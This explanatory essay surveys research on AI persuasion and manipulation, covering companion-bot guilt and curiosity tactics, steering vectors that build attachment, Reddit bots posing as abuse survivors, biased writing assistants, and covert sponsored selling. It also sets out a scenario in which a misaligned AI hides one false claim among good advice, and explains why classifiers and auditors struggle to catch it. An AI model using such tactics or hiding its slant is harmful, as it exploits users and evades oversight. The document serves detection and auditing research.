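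The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or pretended to hold the user back (13%). A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. It is unclear how much of this the companies intended. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive reply may have come from how someone had written the character.

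To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. People could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people only read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

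| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (separate group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

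All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, though even the most effective added less than a minute and a half on average. Some of that extra time may have had little to do with emotion, because the neutral reply politely ended the conversation while the tactics gave people something to respond to. An ordinary friendly question might also have kept them talking, but the experiment did not include one.

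Curiosity explained why the hint of "one more thing" worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person wrote "You have been more than enough" to reassure a companion that said it feared being alone again.

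The hint was the most effective tactic, and it did not make readers more likely to say they would quit, though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The needy and forceful replies caused much more resentment. The readers were imagining an app rather than using one, and they answered immediately, so the experiment can't show whether real users come to resent these tactics later. The neutral reply was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the hint look better by comparison.

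In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so people evidently don't need a relationship with a chatbot to become curious. They might need one to feel guilty, and the researchers suggest that a single short conversation is too little to make people feel responsible for a chatbot.

### Attachment over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at Oxford and AISI followed 2,028 British adults for long enough to see attachment develop. They asked participants to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how much the chatbot encouraged a relationship, for example by expressing emotion, claiming to have had life experiences, or showing personal interest in the user.

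They did this by changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list *v* that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it to the model's own numbers *h*, giving

*h* + λ*v*.

λ ranges from −1 to +1. The model behaves as usual at 0, becomes warmer at positive values, and becomes more distant at negative ones. This lets researchers set the strength precisely and makes it harder for users to talk the model out of its assigned manner.

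At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the distant ones. But people with a warm chatbot were on average six points sadder when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month. They were also six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the month, and declined faster with the warm versions.

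The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. About 23% of participants showed it. The researchers estimate that one more person would develop the pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters. These signs of attachment appeared in a general population and fall well short of a diagnosis. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and some sadness is normal when a month's routine ends.

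The month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the personal ones had no effect, but this comparison was not randomized.

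Warmth had its greatest effect at a moderate level, λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 and that models had been getting warmer since 2023, so ordinary assistants were moving towards the level that creates the most attachment.

The experiment shows that a developer can produce attachment without giving people any benefit that would justify it. But becoming attached is different from being influenced to do a particular thing, and the experiment did not test whether attached users are easier to persuade, or whether "I need you" works better after a month than after 15 minutes.

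### More manipulation without more persuasion

A model can use manipulative tactics often and still change few minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures the tactics and their results separately. It argues that trying to subvert someone's judgement is a harm even when it fails. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

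The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, divided money between two fictional investment funds, or chose between two fictional food supplements. A third of them read cards that mostly favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

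An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal.

The results differed much less. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither version clearly beat the other. On investments, both also persuaded more people than the cards did to stake part of a real bonus. There, the instruction to manipulate helped only to strengthen beliefs people already leaned towards. On health, the instruction helped to reverse people's preferences, while the version with only a goal was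 worse than the cards at strengthening them.

One possible reason is that the conversations differed less than the percentages suggest. Each person received at least five replies. If manipulative replies were scattered at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations with the uninstructed model would contain at least one, compared with 84% for the instructed model. These figures are rough, because manipulative replies probably cluster in certain conversations. But the comparison was between some manipulation and more of it, so it does not show how well the model would have done with none.

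Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to act on the policy and health questions, for example by giving up part of their bonus, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A test that measures only beliefs could therefore miss some of a model's influence.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

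### Three accounts of manipulation

Calling these tactics manipulative assumes some idea of what manipulation is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle sorts the main accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

The most familiar account of manipulation is that it bypasses reason, but this is also the hardest to make precise. Taken literally, it covers subliminal advertising and hypnosis but hardly anything a chatbot does, since the user reads every message and can think about it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence. That definition covers an AI companion whose warmth serves to keep people paying, but it leaves out a plea like "Please don't leave, I need you!", which hides neither the emotional appeal nor its purpose. If every influence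 other than giving reasons counts as bypassing reason, the account becomes far too broad and includes dressing smartly for a job interview.

The philosopher Moti Gorin also argues that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons. In his example, James wants to inherit Jacques's fortune and knows that Jacques would think life not worth living if God did not exist. James gives him sound arguments that God does not exist, and Jacques kills himself.

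On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Deception is the special case in which the fault is a false belief. Shakespeare's Iago misleads Othello about his wife and also makes him jealous enough to cloud his judgement. This account explains what is wrong with an AI companion that makes users feel guilty for going to bed. It doesn't cover manipulation through charm or open peer pressure, which may involve no trick.

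Defenders of this account disagree over who decides that a mental state is faulty. Noggle's early version and some others require the manipulator to regard it as faulty. This is hard to apply to a language model, for the same reason that it is hard to say whether a model lies. Under other versions, the question is whether the user's guilt is in fact unwarranted, which is easier to judge.

The pressure account covers peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail, because they penalize refusal. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. The account leaves out tricks that work without pressure, though few of its defenders think pressure is the only kind of manipulation.

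| Tactic | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | No | Yes, if the need is false | Yes |
| "One more thing" | The motive may be | Yes, if there is nothing worth hearing | Very little |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | No | No | Yes, though only in words |
| Warmth that encourages attachment | The motive may be | Only if it includes false claims | No |
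| False urgency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer pressure | No | Only if the peers' views are misreported | Yes |

None of these accounts covers every case in the table. Joel Rudinow combined them in 1978 by defining manipulation as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A definition like his seems to fit the companion apps best. The people who reassured a needy chatbot knew that it was an AI, so they may not have stayed because of a false belief about its feelings. Many seem to have stayed out of politeness, which is a good habit among people but serves no purpose with a program designed to prolong the conversation. Exploiting that habit is manipulative even if the program deceives nobody.

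Rudinow's definition may be too broad, because almost any preference could count as a weakness. A user who enjoys a warm conversation and wants more of it is not obviously making a mistake. The month-long experiment helps somewhat to distinguish preferences from weaknesses. If people keep seeking conversations that they enjoy less and that do them no good, the warmth more plausibly exploits a weakness than satisfies a preference.

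### When fear is a good reason

Emotional influence is not manipulative in itself. Suppose the system in the housing cooperative tells the member that the wiring in the stairwell is dangerous, and shows her an electrician's report and a photograph of scorch marks. She is frightened and votes for the maintenance contract, which covers the wiring. If the report is genuine, her fear is a sensible response to a real danger. Without that fear, she might understand the report and still do nothing.

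Now suppose the electrician had put the risk of a fire at one in 100,000 a year. The system leaves that figure in the report but sends her picture after picture of burnt-out flats until she can think of little else. Every picture may be genuine, and she may believe nothing false. But her fear is out of proportion to the danger, and it keeps her from considering other things, such as the price. Noggle's early account of manipulation includes both inducing emotions that do not suit the situation and drawing excessive attention to something that matters less.

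This suggests that one can apply the removal test to emotional appeals by bringing the emotion into proportion rather than removing it altogether. Here, that means pointing out how small the risk is and giving her a day to calm down. If she still votes yes, the pictures did not determine her choice. In the case of the dangerous wiring, the same treatment would leave her afraid, because the danger is still there.

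The same reasoning applies to other emotions. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, but the pictures are not obviously manipulative, because the disease really is that bad. It may also be fair to make someone feel guilty about a plan that would seriously wrong another person. An AI system could also manipulate someone without arousing any emotion, by soothing them when they ought to be alarmed.

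Counting emotional appeals is therefore an imperfect way to measure manipulation. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics the AI judge found in the DeepMind conversations. Unless the judge reliably excluded proportionate warnings, some of the 8.8% may have been fair comment on policies that carried real risks.

### What the public counts as manipulation

Most people who talk to chatbots have not read these theories and judge influence differently. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (2025), Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, at Bath Spa University and the University of Bath, compiled 42 techniques of influence from earlier research and asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 of them. Participants imagined someone trying to talk them into doing something that would benefit that person but that they themselves might be reluctant to do. They placed each technique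 on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion), and also rated how harmful, effective and hidden it was.

Logical reasons came closest to persuasion, at 1.9, and threats closest to coercion, at 6.6. Emotional techniques ranged between these, with humour at 2.8, an emotional plea at 3.6, arousing guilt at 4.5 and using anger at 4.9. So the participants, like the philosophers, did not treat emotion as manipulative in itself.

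When the researchers grouped the ratings statistically, two groups fitted the data better than three. Eighteen techniques fell mainly under persuasion. Twelve, including guilt, peer pressure and threats, fell into a group that combined manipulation with coercion. The remaining ten, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, could belong to either group. Promises of reward, like bribes, are hard to classify.

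These results count against defining manipulation as hidden influence, because people thought the speaker's intentions were more hidden in the persuasive techniques than in the manipulative ones. They rated friendliness as the most covert technique (5.1 out of 7), while guilt scored 3.1 and threats 1.7. But the 40 techniques did not include plain lying, which is probably the most hidden form of manipulation, so manipulation may have looked more open than it is. The scale also placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, which favors the pressure account, and participants had no way to say that trickery belongs on a different scale.

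Muir and colleagues asked about a conversation between two humans. People might judge a chatbot's friendliness more harshly because they suspect a commercial motive, or more leniently because they don't take it seriously.

### Emotional appeals compared with facts

On political questions, facts worked better than moral appeals in the large British experiments, and the election chatbots were much less persuasive without them. The DeepMind correlations with fear and guilt are weak evidence in the same direction. The Bath participants also expected logical reasons and evidence to work best on them, rating their effectiveness 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for an emotional plea, 3.2 for guilt and 2.0 for anger. Such expectations are only a moderate guide to what works. Muir and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.42 between a message's perceived and actual effectiveness.

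They also rated friendliness 4.2, as high as logic. Warmth may make people more willing to listen to an argument, an effect that would be hard to detect in experiments where researchers pay people to listen. The political experiments also measured opinions after one short conversation with a stranger. An emotional appeal may have more effect from a companion that someone has talked to every day for a month.

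Emotional appeals work better when the aim is a quick action rather than a change of opinion. "You're leaving already?" contains no facts in favor of staying, yet it more than doubled the time people stayed after saying goodbye. The most effective farewell aroused curiosity by withholding information. Curiosity is an emotion but also a desire to know something, so this farewell does not fit neatly into a comparison between emotional and factual appeals.

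Facts and emotions are hard to separate. Claude's fact-based fundraising also earned higher ratings than the canvassers' for emotional appeal. A sentence about how many children a pound can feed states a fact, but it may persuade people partly because of how it makes them feel.

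## Why persuasion can be harder to detect than a threat

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta".

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, summarised the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software randomly chose one of three approaches for each post. In the first, models were given only the post. In the second, they were also given another model's guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge picked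 one by knockout tournament, and an account posted it about 15 minutes later.

The accounts also used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers read every comment before it was posted. Linch finds how easily the models lied more telling than their success rate.

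The AI's replies earned a delta 18% of the time with personal information, 17% without it and 9% with the specially trained model, compared with 2.7% for human commenters. The personalised version did better than 99% of users.

These figures should be treated with some caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because people had deleted the others. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. Most human commenters don't write 16 drafts, and few can claim first-hand experience of the post's subject. The researchers did not compare replies with and without false identities, so nobody knows how much the lies helped.

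### How the experiment came to light

The forum's users found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators told the members on 26 April, in an announcement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They said they would have refused permission, and they asked the university to stop publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publishing. It said suppressing the results would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

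The researchers apologised after users protested and while Reddit was preparing legal demands. They said they would not publish the results and had stopped using the data. The university described this as the researchers' own decision. The figures have therefore never been peer reviewed.

The researchers report that no user suggested an AI had written the comments, but some members may have suspected a bot and not felt free to say so. The moderators had to explain that one of the forum's rules did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement. Reddit claims to have found most of the accounts before the researchers confessed, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Its safety teams look for inauthentic accounts, so they presumably noticed how the accounts behaved rather than anything odd in the arguments. Thirteen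 accounts were still active when the moderators made their announcement.

### Who has to notice

The members reading the arguments and the staff looking for fake accounts had different information, so how hard persuasion is to detect depends on who is in a position to detect it. The target or an onlooker may notice the influence, or an auditor with the logs may be able to establish that it occurred.

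| | Target | Onlooker | Auditor with the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Must notice it, or it cannot work | Often sees nothing unless the target speaks up | Can usually tell from one message |
| Lie | Does not notice while it works | Can notice by checking the fact | Can prove the falsehood if the truth is known, but intent is harder |
| Persuasion | Notices the argument, but perhaps not its slant or purpose | Sees an ordinary conversation | Can read the argument, but needs something to compare it with |

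An auditor who reads the blackmail email from the simulations knows at once that something is wrong. Some threats are harder to recognise, such as a remark that it would be a shame if the board found out, but the objectionable part is usually there in the text.

Persuasion can be harder to detect than a threat because what makes it objectionable is often a fact outside the message, such as a hidden sponsor, a missing quote or a commenter who does not exist. People don't object to an argument merely for being an argument, and the people on r/ChangeMyView had asked for one. A reader could not tell from the sentence "I work at a domestic violence shelter" that a machine wrote it, though the researchers' logs would show this.

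### Writing assistants with an opinion

The clearest evidence that people miss persuasion comes from research on tools that finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

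People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

Only 10% of people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted them. Yet the people it contradicted were less likely to think it had influenced their argument (about 20%, compared with 34%), perhaps because noticing the slant made them feel safe from it.

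Some of the same researchers published a larger study in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the first of the study's two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions also moved closer. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

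The second experiment measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks in advance, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the question combined the two qualities, so someone who noticed the slant could still have agreed with that description because the suggestions seemed reasonable. The share who failed to notice may therefore be lower.

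*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why an AI writing assistant's influence is hard to feel. The researchers interviewed 19 writers about replays of their sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began reading a suggestion before they had finished thinking. The suggestion gave them a topic, which they wrote about in their own words. Final essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted. The writers felt fully in control because they could edit every word, and ideas they had picked up from suggestions seemed like their own.

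Chatbots can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a model without knowing that it might have a partisan bias, and the bias affected their decisions regardless of their earlier beliefs.

### Noticing a sales pitch

Opinions on social media have no correct answer, so it is hard to say what the writers should have noticed. The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gave shoppers something more definite to notice. In them, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed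 no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People choosing one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it also tried to hide the persuasion. Some of these reports probably came from general suspicion. The figures imply that about 12% of people using the ordinary search page also reported bias, and their guesses about which books it favoured were close to chance.

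Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so the open persuader added 41 percentage points to that and the hidden one added 21. So a persuader may have to give up influence to avoid notice.

Noticing the sponsorship did not protect people much either. More than half still chose a sponsored book when every sponsored book was labeled, which fits the failure of the warnings about writing assistants. Once people learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. Most people who had preferred their book to the dollar still did. This comes close to the removal test, except that people could only exchange the book for money, not for another book.

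### How many people it takes to see a shift

An onlooker who suspects persuasion can try to detect it from its effects. Suppose a regulator thinks that a popular assistant is moving its users towards one side of a political question. It asks people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and compares users of the assistant with a similar group who do not use it. If the ratings have a standard deviation of *s* and the assistant shifts them by *d*, the number of people the regulator needs in each group is

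*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a shift that isn't there, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"). With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a three-point shift takes about 1,090 people per group. Detecting a one-point shift takes about 9,800, because a shift a third as large requires nine times as many people.

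Much of the spread in the ratings comes from people who disagreed all along, and the regulator can allow for that if it also has ratings from beforehand. If *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later ratings, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*².

| Shift in points | No earlier rating | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58 | 44 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,090 | 820 | 390 |
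| 1 | 9,800 | 7,350 | 3,530 |

In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI achieved an effect of roughly thirteen points, which a study of about 120 people could detect. Strong persuasion can therefore be detected statistically. Small shifts are harder to detect, but they can still matter if they affect millions of people.

In practice, the regulator would have a harder task. It usually has no earlier ratings, and people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't, a problem that a larger sample can't fix. If the regulator can't tell who used the assistant, and only one in ten people in the affected group did, a three-point shift among users becomes an average shift of 0.3 points across the group. Detecting that would take about 109,000 people per group.

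No calculation of this kind can identify an individual victim. Even when earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier rating leaves an unexplained spread of 15 points in a person's later rating, which is too wide to reveal a shift of three points. But a threat can be identified from a single message, even if few people receive one.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because reading a threat reveals an attempt, while the survey measures an effect. The regulator would also need a comparison group to measure how often threats changed people's behaviour. But it would rarely need to know this, because a threat to publish someone's messages is objectionable whether or not it works, while a slanted answer that changes nobody's mind may not be worth a regulator's time.

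### Bad advice among good advice

Persuasion can escape notice by shifting many people slightly. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes another way, which is to place a single false claim among many true ones.

In one example, an AI system tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The system has been right before, even about things that surprised her, so she has good reason to believe it again. Her chief of staff raises similar doubts about the adviser, and a think tank's report seems to confirm them, but both relied on the same system. When she asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the system gives her the weakest it can find. Nothing distinguishes this claim from the system's good advice, and she can't check everything without losing the time the system saves her.

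Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gives a user 1,000 pieces of advice a year, and five of them serve someone else's interests. If she checks 20 at random, she has only about a 10% chance of checking any of the five. She would have to check about 130 for an even chance. If the assistant also makes 20 honest mistakes a year, a bad piece of advice she finds is four times as likely to be an honest mistake as one of the five.

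The example assumes that the system is far more capable than people at office work, that it has the goal of deceiving her, and that no one has taken precautions against it. The basic problem can arise under much weaker assumptions, because a shop's assistant could hide one sponsored product among honest recommendations. But the argument is weaker if the person checks the advice that matters most instead of a random sample. Few people would dismiss a longtime adviser without first asking him to explain. Steered advice also tends to err in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes should vary, so someone who collected enough bad advice might see the pattern.

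### How well classifiers find manipulation

Software can read far more conversations than any person, so an auditor might hope to find manipulation automatically. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this. It studied company chatbots that use a customer's distress, poverty or other difficulty to push whatever the company wants to sell.

Researchers first asked each of 15 models to choose between two options with no instructions from a company. They then gave the model a hidden company goal of promoting the other option. In one case, an airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no company goal. Once it had the goal, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the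 company's option, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do so.

Classifiers trained on such replies identified the exploitative ones with 79% accuracy. General-purpose language models without this training averaged 62% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

If manipulation is rare, most of the replies flagged by a classifier with 79% accuracy will be false positives. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are exploitative, and the classifier is right 79% of the time about both exploitative and non-exploitative replies. It would flag 79 of the exploitative replies and 2,079 of the others, so fewer than 4% of the flagged replies would be exploitative. The classifier could still help an auditor decide what to read first, or compare one company's chatbot with another's.

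Telling whether a company had ordered the push was harder still, because models sometimes push an option on their own. When the company told the chatbot to hide its goal, a classifier trained only on open pushes ranked a reply written under a goal above one written without a goal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training it on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. An auditor can therefore detect hidden goals from the text, but needs some idea of how companies hide them.

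Other tests give mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues compared human ratings with those of the AI judge that counted manipulative tactics in Google DeepMind's conversations. The judge's accuracy was 57%, and about 70% of the examples it flagged were manipulative, so the counts of tactics are approximate. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) found that older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 scored between 65% and 90%. They were consistently worst at spotting text that undermines a person's autonomy, which is close to most theories' definition of manipulation.

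People disagree about these cases too. Jiang and colleagues' two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply pushed an option, but noticeably less on whether it exploited the customer. A classifier can't be much more reliable than the labels it learns from. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) says that earlier research relied on simulated or debate-style conversations, although covert manipulation is most likely when people ask everyday questions.

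### Silent victims, lasting lies and complete records

Threats are easier than persuasion for the target to detect, but not always for everyone else. The laboratory comparisons leave out the possibility that the only witness to a threat may not want to speak. A blackmailed executive knows what is happening to him, but reporting it could expose the secret he wants to protect. If he pays and the blackmailer keeps quiet, the threat may stay secret. A slanted answer that an assistant gives to a million people is harder for each of them to recognise, but any one of them can show it to a journalist without embarrassment.

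Lies can also last a long time, even when the truth is available. The essay about the politician cites tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. A company's false claim about its product can therefore be harder to expose than an open argument for buying it, which any reader can recognise as advertising. How easily people notice an influence depends more on how well it is concealed than on whether it is soft or hard.

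AI persuasion is also easier to investigate than human persuasion. A salesman's conversations usually leave no record, and nobody can repeat one with his commission removed. A chatbot's conversations are already in writing, and an auditor with access to the model can ask it the same question a thousand times, with and without the suspected instruction. Jiang and colleagues did essentially this to create their data. Comparing the answers avoids the sample-size problem, because the auditor no longer has to look for a small shift among people who already disagree.

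If the logs include the company's instructions, the auditor may not need an experiment. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers struggled to infer a hidden goal from the conversation, but anyone reading the chatbot's instruction could see, as easily as they could see a threat, that its objective was to get the customer to choose a particular option. The auditor would still need repeated tests if the slant came from training, because there would be no written instruction revealing it.

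Outsiders rarely have access to the conversation logs. The company that profits from the persuasion usually holds them, and customers may not want strangers to read their conversations. The logs also cannot show what a customer would have chosen without the persuasion. An auditor could prove that an airline's chatbot pushed a voucher on a customer and still not know whether she would have taken it anyway.

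## How far AI persuasion could exceed the human level in the world

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". His post, which Tadepalli reproduces, does not define "superhuman", and people use the word for at least three levels of ability. An AI system could be more persuasive than most people, more persuasive than the best human persuaders, or able to make almost anyone do almost anything. Elon Musk seemed to mean something like the third level when he wrote in October 2026 that many people would get "one-shotted" by superintelligences, meaning won over at the first attempt.

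AI models are already more persuasive than most people in text conversations with strangers. In the contest with expert persuaders, the models had almost three times the effect of ordinary participants.

It is less clear that AI systems are more persuasive than the best humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the variation among their human persuaders to predict how often a new recruit would do better than the AI. The chance was highest for people like the tournament winners, at 0.09%. The winners came from roughly the top tenth of the entrants. If they were typical of the top tenth of Britain's more than 50 million adults, about 4,500 people in Britain could still out-persuade the AI. The prediction for this group rests on only 87 people, so the true number could be very different.

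The AI's influence in the experiments fell far short of controlling people. Among participants who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect for a 14-minute chat, but more than half of the opponents still did not support the position, even though agreeing would have required nothing of them.

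### What could make AI more persuasive

The best-supported reason to expect AI to become more persuasive is that it can be trained on people's measured responses. The reward model in the British experiments on political persuasion was trained this way, although it improved commercial models only slightly.

A Go program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, but an AI learning to persuade has to practise on people. This is slower, but a large developer could afford it. At the £12 an hour that participants earned in the expert contest, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, so a million would cost £2.8 million. A company with a popular chatbot could also learn from its users' conversations without paying anyone.

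Deciding which response to train on is harder. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a model about either one of eight real petitions or a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations about a petition lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

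The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Training a model on opinion ratings might therefore make it better at changing minds but not at getting people to act.

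The two effects may still be related. The researchers found correlations close to zero (0.05 and 0.18), but they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, and don't rule out a moderate correlation.

Software can also hold many conversations at once, which increases its reach without making any single conversation more persuasive. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, the same budget would win over only 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters.

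There is much less evidence that memory of the user, or trust earned over months, would make AI more persuasive. Personal information made little difference in the British experiments, but it consisted of a few facts and opinions rather than a year of private conversations. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a politician who believes her AI system's claims about a disloyal adviser because the system has a long record of good advice. The existing experiments can't measure how much such a record would help, because no system can build one in 14 minutes.

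### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

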